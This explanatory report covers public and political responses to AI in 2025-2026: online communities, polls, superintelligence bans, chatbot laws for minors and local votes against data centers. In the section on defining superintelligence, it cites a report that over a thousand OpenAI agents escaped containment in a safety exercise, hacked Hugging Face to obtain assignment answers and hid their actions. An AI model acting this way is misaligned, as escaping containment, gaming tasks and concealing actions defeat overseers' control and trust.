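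The terms "anti-AI" and "pro-AI" would not have predicted those answers, and they hide that a regulator could require some of the conditions, such as labels, an off switch and limits on where data goes. But the interviewers did not ask about laws, and someone who wants a label on Bluesky may not want Congress to mandate one. People also tend to concede more in an hour of friendly conversation with a researcher than on an angry subreddit, so the interviews probably make skeptics look somewhat more flexible than they are, and the forums less flexible.

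Reddit posts about AI also vary widely by subject. An analyst used software to group 6,374 posts from January 29 to March 1, 2026, and found 23 recognizable topics, the largest with only about 10% of the posts. Some of the variety comes from the 40 search terms used to collect the posts, which were as different as "AI alignment" and "AI replace jobs". The angriest groups of posts were about losing work to AI, machine-made spam, cheating in schools and broken trust in particular AI companies, while posts about regulation were close to neutral. This difference in tone is more informative than the variety of topics, and suggests that people write more bitterly about things that have already happened to them than about the rules that might prevent them.

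### Rules that communities make for themselves

Moderators can act directly on their members' objections by banning AI content. *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2024) compared the rules of 227,737 English-language subreddits in July 2023 and November 2024. The share with a rule on AI doubled from 0.6% to 1.2%. Among the largest 1% of subreddits, it rose from 8.4% to 17.1%. Of the 4,458 AI rules found in 2024, 55% banned AI content outright, 24% banned it with exceptions, and 18% required people to disclose it.

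These rules are use bans on a very small scale, and the reasons for them are often modest. Rules on AI were most common in communities about art and celebrities, and moderators most often cited concerns about quality and authenticity. Celebrity forums tended to ban AI images alongside low-resolution pictures and white borders. Another forum bans AI images because its purpose is to collect photographs of real places that look like scenes from a Wes Anderson film. A moderator can consistently enforce that rule and still use a chatbot. The spread of these rules therefore shows that AI content annoys many communities, but not how many people want government bans.

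In April 2026 the moderators of r/programming, which has 6.9 million members, began a trial ban of two to four weeks on posts about large language models. According to Tom's Hardware's *The largest programming community on Reddit just banned all content*, the ban covered news of model releases, guides to building models, and questions about whether AI will replace programmers. Technical explanations of machine learning were still welcome. The forum had already banned text written by language models, and the new rule extended to discussion of them. Members who use AI all day at work could support it just because they were tired of reading about AI.

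In October, the moderators of r/opensource, a forum for software whose code anyone may use and modify, adopted a stricter policy and barred AI projects (Zorz, 2026, *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*). They also set requirements for a project's age, number of contributors and existing audience, and banned posts that authors had translated with AI. Popular AI (2026), in *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers*, pointed out that someone could maintain useful software alone for years and still fail these tests. After a backlash, the moderators promised to revisit the rules.

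The episode shows a practical problem with any ban on AI content, including a legal ban. Moderators can't reliably tell whether a person or a machine wrote a program, so they go by signs such as the number of contributors, and catch the wrong people. The translation rule also covered a use that some of the skeptics Mahinpei and colleagues interviewed were glad to allow, because it lets people take part who otherwise couldn't.

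Ziggit, a forum for users of the programming language Zig, restricts projects made with AI without banning them all. Its *AI/LLM Policy Updates* requires members who show off a project to disclose any use of AI and attach a tag that other members can mute. Moderators still remove projects they judge to be "slop" or "vibe-coded", meaning written by AI with little oversight. The policy makes less work for moderators than the r/opensource rules do because members label their own projects, but it relies on them to do so honestly.

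### The comments to the White House

Forum posts rarely reach a government, but some researchers have submitted findings drawn from them. Rao, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *ECHO*, collected 3,137 accounts of AI at work from 20 subreddits for writers, artists, lawyers, nurses, programmers, teachers and others. In September 2024 they submitted their findings to a European Union consultation on rules for general-purpose AI, although its form had not explicitly asked about jobs. Of the accounts from creative workers, 63% were about people losing work, compared with 14% of those from teachers. Most of the teachers' accounts (73%) were about using AI to work better. Because these communities are not devoted to fighting AI, the difference between occupations is more informative than a similar result from r/antiai would be. The percentages still reflect which stories people chose to tell, not how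 often each thing happens.

In early 2025 the US government asked for comments on the AI Action Plan that President Trump had ordered. The White House received more than 10,000 responses over seven weeks ending on March 15. The government had named universities, industry groups, companies, and state, local and tribal governments among those it wanted to hear from, but most of the responses came from private individuals.

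The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the comments with the finished plan. It counted about 755 submissions from organizations and more than 9,000 from individuals. Nearly all the individuals raised the risk that AI training infringes copyright. The organizations made a much wider range of requests, including AI education and retraining, a stronger power grid, partnerships between government and industry, a national privacy law, and safeguards on high-risk uses of AI. They disagreed on whether the government should focus on speeding up innovation or on setting rules.

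The plan, released on July 23, 2025, addressed education, energy and partnerships. It went further on data centers than commenters had asked, promising faster permits and looser environmental rules. It left out copyright, privacy legislation and safeguards for high-risk uses. It also made "woke AI" a priority, though few organizations had mentioned it, and told federal agencies to consider withholding AI money from states whose AI rules might hinder the funding's purpose. Trump did raise copyright in his speech announcing the plan, arguing that enforcement should not go so far as to hold back innovation.

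The plan offered nothing on the one demand that almost every individual made, and the response in the speech was unfavorable. Sending 9,000 letters was not enough, but different comments might not have fared better. Trump's order had already committed the government to "global AI dominance" before anyone wrote in, and the government didn't have to follow the majority of comments. The plan is also only advisory, and changing copyright law would require Congress.

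An organized appeal is the most plausible explanation for the near-unanimity of the individuals. The request covered everything from chip manufacturing to scientific research, so thousands of strangers were unlikely to settle on the same issue by chance, and creative workers have unions, guilds and large online followings through which a call for comments can spread. Such an appeal wouldn't make the letters insincere, but the file would then show which group of skeptics was best at getting people to write, as does the prominence of Glaze and Nightshade on Reddit. In polls of the general public, keeping AI under human control and protecting workers come out near the top. The IAPP's count also doesn't separate people who wanted payment from people who wanted training on their work to stop.

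### Whether hostility online is only a loud minority

People who defend AI often say that the anger online comes from a noisy few. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026), a book on AI in the creative industries, calls the backlash "the disproportionate amplification of a loud minority" and contrasts it with a silent majority that is adopting the technology. It cites a survey in which 55% of people across 26 countries saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products. It also cites a 2024 YouGov poll across 17 markets, in which nearly a third of consumers felt more positive about generative AI than a year earlier and 22% felt more negative. Its other example is the horror film *Late Night with the Devil*, which opened well in 2024 despite calls for a boycott over three AI-generated images.

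The claim is right about who posts. Only 2,464 of the 175,246 Reddit users in Zhang and colleagues' data, or 1.4%, ever posted about an action against AI, and Reddit users are not a cross-section of the public.

The claim does not describe what most Americans think. Representative US surveys find more negative than positive views of AI, and majorities who say it is developing too fast. The evidence in *Dream Machine* doesn't contradict these findings. An average over 26 countries can be favorable even if American opinion is not. The YouGov figures measure whether people's feelings had changed, and someone can feel better about AI than last year and still dislike it. The 26-country and YouGov surveys are also older than the American polls of 2026.

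People who bought a ticket to the film showed only that three images were not enough to keep them at home. They might still want a law that makes studios disclose AI or pay for training data, just as people who buy cheap clothes may support a higher minimum wage. Widespread use of AI doesn't prove support for it either. *Dream Machine* itself reports surveys of game developers in which the share with a negative view of generative AI rose from 18% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, while 36% used it themselves. These developers seem more like people using a tool they have come to resent than a silent majority in favor of it.

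Online opinion is not always more hostile to AI than public opinion. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) found mostly positive sentiment in the months after ChatGPT appeared, especially among people in occupations more exposed to AI. These results suggest that posting online does not simply magnify anger. Findings depend heavily on which site researchers study and when.

Most Americans share the committed skeptics' unease about AI, but they care less about it, and few vote based on it.

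## What skeptics would ban and what they would regulate

Proposals to "ban AI" differ in what they forbid, whom they bind, how long they last and who can end them. Most of these proposals, and the milder rules many skeptics want, use one of five legal instruments.

### Five instruments

An outright ban has no built-in end. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled one on September 23, 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, says that no person or company could develop or deploy superintelligence and that violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

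A moratorium can expire before anyone has learned more about the technology. The same bill would pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Sanders's March bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would also place a moratorium on data centers.

A conditional prohibition puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build, and the ban stays unless they meet it. The "ban" that one in five voters preferred to safety standards in the AI Policy Institute's survey was a conditional prohibition.

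A ban on particular uses of AI leaves the underlying models legal. Mandatory standards also allow the models, but only after developers pass tests. In September 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill to have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models. Companies that refused testing would pay at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

Applied to superintelligence, the five would work roughly like this. The use ban is an invented example.

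| Instrument | What it forbids | Who must obey | When it ends | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | Building or deploying superintelligence | Everyone | Only by repeal | Congress |
| Moratorium | Developing advanced AI | Developers of advanced AI | When safety rules exist | The agency that writes them |
| Conditional prohibition | Building superintelligence | Everyone | When someone shows it is safe | An expert body, a legislature or nobody in particular |
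| Use ban | Letting superintelligence control weapons | Armed forces and suppliers | Only by repeal | Congress, with courts settling doubtful cases |
| Mandatory standards | Releasing a system that has not passed its tests | Developers of the most powerful models | For each system, when it passes | The testing agency |

If a company finishes training a model and discovers that it outperforms the company's own researchers at nearly everything, the company has already broken the law under an outright ban or a conditional prohibition. Under a moratorium, it may have done nothing wrong if the rules came out the month before. Under mandatory standards, the outcome depends on whether the tests can detect the danger. A use ban has no effect until someone connects the model to a weapon, so it offers little to people who fear that the model will act on its own. A ban on superintelligence doesn't help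 a parent whose child has grown attached to a chatbot that is already on the market.

The Sanders and Casar bill combines a permanent ban, a moratorium and an approval requirement. After the moratorium, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

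### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known conditional prohibition is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single sentence that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The statement has 71,390 signatures, according to its web page, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. Early signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was national security adviser to President Obama.

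Under this wording, both conditions must be met before a government lifts the prohibition, but meeting them would not oblige it to do so. The wording also leaves open who would judge whether they had been met.

Whether scientists could ever reach a consensus depends on how much risk counts as safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences. In it, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task, while most put the chance lower. If "safely" meant a risk below 10%, a majority may already have agreed in 2023, though that falls short of a broad consensus. A standard as strict as the one regulators apply to nuclear plants would require evidence that nobody has.

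Such evidence is hard to get even for today's chatbots. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers. None of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When anyone could try, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. An expert panel that met after the first result might have declared the system robust.

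Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety group, suggest firmer signs of readiness: a research field with a years-long record of solving AI control problems, agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They think this could take decades. Conditions like these can be met in principle, but a country that signed up would have to plan for a ban with no foreseeable end.

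Public buy-in is easier to measure but also easier to manipulate. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for something close to a ban ranged from 21% to 82% depending on the alternative, so a government could get the result it wanted by choosing the question. A referendum or a vote in Congress would be harder to manipulate. Timing is also a problem, because people mostly came to accept cars and cellphones by using them, and they could not come to accept superintelligence that way if the first one might escape control.

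Finke looked at how eight arms-control and environmental agreements end, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None set out specific criteria that would void the whole treaty once its goal was met, though most had rules for a country that wanted to leave early. Finke proposes a five-year limit on AI training, during which a new organization would draft the conditions for relaxing it. If the member countries could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. This plan specifies who decides, but disagreement could let the limit lapse, whereas under the Statement it would keep the ban in place.

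The policy analyst Dean Ball objected to the Statement on other grounds, according to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a blog post by thezvi, one of the signers. Ball said he would have stayed silent if the signers had simply said never, but "until proven safe" worried him because he didn't see how existing research could go on under such a rule. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was surprised because he had assumed that the signers added the condition to win over people like Ball. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, answered that campaigners called for a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball replied that restrictions on child labor are far easier to carry out.

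Tegmark's comparison justifies signing a statement of purpose, and thezvi reads the sentence as such a statement, meant to show how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence. The comparison doesn't help an inspector decide which research is illegal.

### How a regulator would recognize superintelligence

In the preamble to the Statement, the Future of Life Institute describes superintelligence as far better than every human at nearly every kind of mental work. A system that made new discoveries in mathematics and broke into any computer network, but often misread pictures, might fall short of this high standard and still be dangerous.

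The Sanders and Casar bill sets a much lower threshold. It covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that could easily be modified to do so. Some models already on sale arguably qualify. Its other test is whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which no agency could safely check by experiment.

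To catch systems earlier, the bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Here too, current systems may already qualify. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their actions. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, but that depends heavily on how the new agency interprets "deceive".

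Scher and colleagues would regulate AI training by the computing power it uses, not by the abilities of the resulting system. Their agreement would forbid any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Inspectors can check this limit because large runs need thousands of specialized chips. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored building.

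A limit on computing power loosens over time, since better methods get more out of the same amount. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run at the legal limit after five years would achieve what took 243 times as much computation at the start (3^5). The strict limit is 100 times the threshold below which a run needs no approval, so after a little over four years, a run that needs no approval could match what the strict limit was meant to stop. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some research on AI methods, a step they admit is "normally a bad idea".

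The draft treaty text in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) takes the same approach. It forbids activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, citing uncertainty about where the threshold lies. A ban on only the finished system may come too late to prevent anything, but a ban on the steps toward it will also stop a good deal of harmless work. Skeptics who think superintelligence is a fantasy have no reason to accept that loss, though people who think the danger is extinction usually will.

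### Use bans

Bans on particular uses of AI have gone much further in American law, especially to protect children. On October 28, 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law against chatbot features that present the chatbot as human, build emotional dependence, encourage self-harm or engage minors in sexual conversation. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the law forbids 12 categories of features and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

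New York's law bans certain chatbot features for minors, so a 15-year-old can still ask a chatbot about algebra. The law also applies well beyond products sold as companions. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) quotes a definition that covers any generative system giving "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language. That probably includes general assistants such as ChatGPT, since even a customer-service bot is exempt only if it cannot discuss anything else.

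California chose standards over a ban. In September its governor signed a law that requires chatbot developers to publish yearly assessments of the risks to children and submit to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). In Florida, the state senate passed a bill to require a parent's permission for companion accounts, but the house speaker refused to hold a vote, as Spitfire News reported. The U.S. House passed a package on children's online safety in June 2026. A Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, some on chatbots, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

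Voters lean toward restricting AI companions for children, though not overwhelmingly. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against federal preemption. In it, 63% of registered voters opposed AI friends or companions for children. That figure includes 23% who would allow exceptions and about 40% who would not. Another 30% had no objection as long as the chatbot did not replace human friends.

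AI therapy raises a similar worry about vulnerable users, but the law can rely on the existing licensing of therapists. In 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI alone, while letting licensed therapists use it for tasks such as scheduling and notes. A therapist who loses business to chatbots and a patient who received bad advice from one can both support that rule, even if they disagree about AI in general.

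Hardly anyone defends sexual deepfakes, which are fake intimate images of real people. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish such images without consent and ordered platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. A broader bill would require platforms to take down any deepfake that the person shown has not licensed. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it in June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). This bill is a harder case because an unlicensed image of a politician may be satire.

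Sellers can use personal data to guess how much a customer will pay and set the price accordingly. A 2025 New York law requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has set a price this way, but it doesn't ban the practice. Someone who thinks the practice is unfair will find disclosure inadequate, especially if every shop in town posts the same notice.

Bans on AI personhood restrict government more than companies. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 barred recognizing AI as a legal person. The practical concern is that a company might otherwise blame its own product for harm, or let the product own property. No American court treats a chatbot as a person, so these laws don't burden anyone yet.

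### Rules with wider support

Large majorities of Americans support particular rules on AI, though the polls cover the whole public and not just skeptics.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on a survey of 5,154 adults in summer 2026. In the survey, 76% said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, 76% said companies should disclose when it makes decisions about customers, and 77% said the same of schools and students. Fewer than 6% disagreed with any of these. The sample came from online panels, but majorities this large would still be majorities after correcting for a large error. Disclosure is also easy to support because it takes nothing away from people who like AI.

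Labels mark an image or text as machine-made. They are harder to enforce than a rule that employers disclose when they use AI to screen applicants, because an employer knows whether it uses AI, but a platform often can't tell whether AI made a picture.

Liability makes a company pay when its product does harm. Toscano and Stone found that about 80% wanted Congress to hold AI companies liable for harm to children. Support for major fines was 70% if a chatbot persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 58% if AI caused a serious error in a legal case, and 43% if it gave a student wrong answers. Respondents seem to have based the punishment on how serious the harm was. Liability also suits skeptics who disagree about what AI can do, since it covers harm from systems that fail and from systems that work too well.

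When the AI Policy Institute asked voters about testing before release, they preferred required reviews to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The most popular rule in its survey was a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, which 86% wanted, including 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. That question offered no alternative, however, and few people would oppose an off switch. A law can require a switch, but to guarantee that it works, researchers would still have to make sure that a very capable system could not copy itself elsewhere before someone pressed it.

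A right to deal with a human comes closest to a ban. Fewer than one in ten people in the Rutgers survey would let AI alone decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% said AI should have no part in it. They could instead have chosen to let AI assist while a person decides, as 34% did for hiring and 26% for parole. Support for keeping AI out of these decisions is more than twice the 21% who preferred a ban on more powerful AI to safety standards.

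Many people who want the right to deal with a human use AI regularly. *Ohioans don't want AI to control us* (King and Gavazzi, 2026) surveyed 501 adults in Ohio, 75% of whom used AI tools at least weekly. More than 70% said human oversight of critical decisions would make AI trustworthy, far more than chose safety audits or privacy protections. But oversight is less than a right to deal with a human. A clerk who approves hundreds of machine recommendations a day nominally provides oversight, even if applicants never talk to anyone.

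### Objections and replies

Critics say the definitions are vague, and they are right about superintelligence. Bans on particular uses are easier to define, but companies have an interest in the wording. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that Google and others have tried to shape state chatbot laws to exempt key products. New York's broad definition avoids such exemptions but also covers products that never caused the problem. Legislators can narrow such a definition later if it proves too broad. They have less room for error with superintelligence, where skeptics fear a single irreversible mistake.

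Enforcement is a bigger problem for bans on development than for bans on use. New York can find violations by talking to a chatbot, and its law sets up a website for complaints. Outsiders can't observe a secret training run this way, so Scher and colleagues would track chips, interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research. Ball worries that a body strong enough to enforce a ban worldwide would have essentially unchecked power. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the monitoring, but answer that without an agreement, one to ten people might control superintelligence. That reply works only for readers who expect someone to build superintelligence soon. Skeptics who doubt that AI will become so capable would see new surveillance powers with no benefit.

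Bans also sacrifice benefits. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington, called the Sanders and Casar bill "a profound mistake" that would slow medical research and keep costs high for families. Casar says he is also excited about medical breakthroughs, and Scher and colleagues would exempt specialized systems such as self-driving cars. Such exemptions would save only some of the benefits, because much of the recent progress in science and mathematics came from general models. The loss grows each year a ban lasts, and supporters should admit that they are asking for a real sacrifice to avoid a risk they consider much larger.

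If one country stops developing AI, others may continue. Scher and colleagues accept this, and estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The Sanders and Casar bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but these seem unlikely soon, since President Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Foreign competition is a weak objection to use bans. If an American company may not offer a sexualized chatbot to a 13-year-old in New York, a Chinese company gains no strategic advantage by making one, and New York's law would apply to it too.

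Skeptics disagree about age checks. To treat children differently, a company has to know who is a child, which means checking adults too. Spitfire News points out that hackers have already stolen identity data collected for such checks, affecting tens of thousands of people. Humans First, a group that campaigns against AI companies, supports the Florida bill, which would probably require age checks. Yet at a town hall the group held in New York, nearly everyone raised a hand when asked if they feared mass surveillance.

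To limit the damage from age checks, New York requires companies to offer at least one way to prove age without a government ID and to delete the age data afterward. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, an ITIF report, Ambrose (2026) proposes avoiding the checks altogether. Parents would mark a child's phone or computer as a child's when they set it up, and apps would have to look for that mark, so adults would not have to prove their age. But the mark protects only children whose parents turn it on, and the parents of a child who confides in a chatbot late at night may well not have done so.

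## Votes and bills against data centers

A large data center needs land, a great deal of electricity and often a zoning change that local officials must approve in public. Opponents of AI can influence that decision, and so can neighbors with no opinion about AI. Towns can't vote on the language models that run in data centers. In the United States, a company needs no permit to train a model, and people everywhere can use it as soon as the company releases it.

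Residents have organized most of these votes. By September 2026, the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia had counted 38 local measures on data centers for the year. Citizen petitions put 31 of them on the ballot, and local governments put the other seven there, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026).

### How a township stopped a data center

In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning commission meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents. The commission was considering a zoning exemption for a billion-dollar data center, reportedly for Meta. "Normally we have like three people at our meetings," the vice chair told them. According to Understanding AI, more than a hundred people spoke against the plan, and the meeting ran past 2 a.m. An organizer described the opponents as everyone from goths to grandmothers with walkers. Almost two-thirds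 of the speakers mentioned water, and one said the complex would destroy the area's rural nature.

In November the township imposed a six-month moratorium on data center development, and the developer later withdrew. The residents did not have to agree about AI, or even discuss it, to get this result. Meta could still build elsewhere.

Heatmap, a news site about energy and climate, found that developers canceled more than 25 data center projects after local opposition in 2025. Those projects represented over $50 billion in spending by AI companies. Of the projects that met local opposition, 40% were canceled. Understanding AI cites these figures, but they don't prove that opposition caused every cancellation, since developers also drop projects when a tenant backs out or the grid cannot supply enough power. In Wilmington, Ohio, one developer's deal reportedly fell through months before residents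 voted on the land for it.

### The votes of November 3, 2026

The side that wanted to restrict data centers won 46 of 47 local measures in ten states and took 73% of about 260,000 votes, according to *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026). Ballotpedia counted 40 wins in 41 measures, as reported in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026).

The two counts include different measures but agree on who won. By type, Lundry's list has four more moratoriums, one more ban and one more advisory vote than the other. All of Lundry's moratoriums were in Maine, where the state does not report results for local questions. His tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), collected those results town by town, and a national count could easily miss some. Ballotpedia later published its own count of 46 out of 47, but it covers the whole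 year up to November 13.

Lundry's averages show that voters were much keener to reject data centers than to approve new procedures.

| Type of measure | Number | Average share for the restricting side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether to have data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project or site | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums | 7 | 74% |
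| Bans above a size or power limit, mostly 25 megawatts | 14 | 71% |
| Rules on process that do not mention data centers | 5 | 51% |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking a tax break | 1 | 87% |

Four of the six votes on specific sites were in Wilmington. The city council had rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centers, and about 80% of voters overturned the decision, even though the developer's deal had reportedly fallen through. The margin was much narrower in Grove City, Ohio, where 55% of voters approved a rule that requires a public vote on large developments of any kind.

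The 46 victories overstate opposition in a typical American town, because towns where nobody objected had no reason to hold a vote. The 260,000 votes came from fewer than 260,000 people, since one person in Wilmington could cast four of them. But opposition extends well beyond these towns. In exit polls by NBC and CBS, 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community, and CBS found majorities of Democrats (87%), independents (78%) and Republicans (62%). *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction in an October poll by Bowling Green State University.

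The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a measure by 325 to 105. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) explains that the measure would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved large projects of any kind. It would not have affected the data center that Applied Digital was already building there, so the result is weak evidence that Harwood likes data centers. The mayor said the requirements would be too expensive for a small city. Supporters blamed the defeat on a campaign against the measure, according to *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026).

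Developers won a clearer victory on December 1, when voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). They were voting on its financing, not on whether to build it. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) lists two more votes this month, on a 180-day moratorium in Hollis, Maine, on December 8 and on a ban on data centers of 25 megawatts or more in Mandan, North Dakota, on December 15.

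No proposal to ban data centers has yet reached a statewide ballot. Backers of a proposed Ohio constitutional amendment to ban data centers above 25 megawatts needed 413,487 signatures by July and fell short. They are now aiming for the November 2027 ballot.

Some candidates made data centers a campaign issue. Sherrod Brown won a US Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio," and Gina Hinojosa beat the governor of Texas after promising to halt new approvals. The number of votes the issue moved is hard to determine. In a survey paid for by OpenAI, the polling firm TrueDot asked half its sample how much candidates' data center positions affected their choice, and 57% reported at least some effect. It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and 33% said yes. 3% named data centers as their most important issue, in line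 with the low priority voters give AI generally.

### The federal bill

Bernie Sanders introduced a U.S. Senate bill on March 25, 2026 that would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale". It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts if they have liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. Inspectors could apply this second test without knowing what the computers are doing, but it would also cover a liquid-cooled supercomputer of that size built for weather forecasting.

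The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws on three subjects and explicitly ended it. The federal government would have to approve AI products before release. Workers would have to share in AI's economic gains, partly through policies to prevent job losses. No new AI data center could raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or take subsidies, and each would need union labor and the consent of the communities it affected.

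This list combines demands from unions, environmentalists, neighbors and people who fear for humanity's future, which gives them a reason to support the same bill. The conditions are very hard to satisfy, because no law can guarantee that AI displaces nobody, and a new data center that runs partly on gas adds to climate change. Read literally, they could keep the halt in place indefinitely, but a later Congress could lift it with a much weaker law because one Congress cannot bind the next.

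Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Passage looks very unlikely, and one forecaster quoted by Understanding AI put the Senate bill's chances at "less than zero". The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, objects that a moratorium would limit internet capacity and slow critical services, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The objection has some merit because AI and ordinary internet services often share a building. But existing sites could keep running, so any shortage would build up slowly.

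### State moratoriums

By June 8, 2026, legislators in 14 states had proposed data center moratoriums, according to Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026). Twelve of these bills had not advanced past introduction. The minimum size of data center covered ranged from 1 megawatt in Virginia to 100 megawatts in Minnesota, Oklahoma, Vermont and Wisconsin, and several bills set no minimum. By August the count had reached at least 15 states, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026).

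Maine's legislature was the first to pass a moratorium on data centers. It would have applied to those above 20 megawatts and lasted until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24. She said she supported a temporary halt and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project with local backing at a former paper mill in the town of Jay.

In New York, legislators first proposed a three-year pause, then on June 4 passed a one-year version for data centers above 20 megawatts. Governor Kathy Hochul instead signed an executive order on July 14, creating the country's first statewide moratorium. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) reports that the order halts only projects above 50 megawatts. It lasts up to a year while officials study the effects on the grid, water, air and climate goals. Dalban's *New York Lawmakers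 Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026) reports that on December 2 lawmakers rallied for a stricter data center bill that had not yet reached the governor.

States have been much more willing to regulate data centers than to halt them. ION Analytics' *Data center moratorium threats, incentive pullbacks, energy costs dominate YTD26 state-level legislative* (2026) counted about 200 bills in 46 states in 2026. Sixteen states had enacted 30 of them by the time most legislatures finished their first sessions. Energy and water costs and cuts to tax incentives were major themes. Texas stopped connecting new data centers to its grid until the grid operator completed an audit. Officials could impose that pause without taking a position on AI, and it may delay more construction than any town's ban.

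### Whether a vote against a data center is a vote against AI

Lundry argues that voters rejected data centers because of their bills, not AI. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, 23% named higher electricity bills, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use, while 15% named harms from AI. Utility concerns therefore outnumbered AI concerns by more than three to one. OpenAI paid for the survey and has an interest in that result, but other polls also suggest that many objections are local.

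In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split evenly on data centers nationally, with 40% opposed, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. At least 25% of these voters therefore opposed a data center in their town but didn't oppose data centers nationally. Someone who objects to AI itself has little reason to make that distinction, because a chatbot works the same wherever its servers are. Factories that make servers and electrical equipment for data centers have also met almost no opposition, although AI depends on them too. However, neighbors have a reason to treat these factories differently, because they bring more permanent jobs than a data center usually does.

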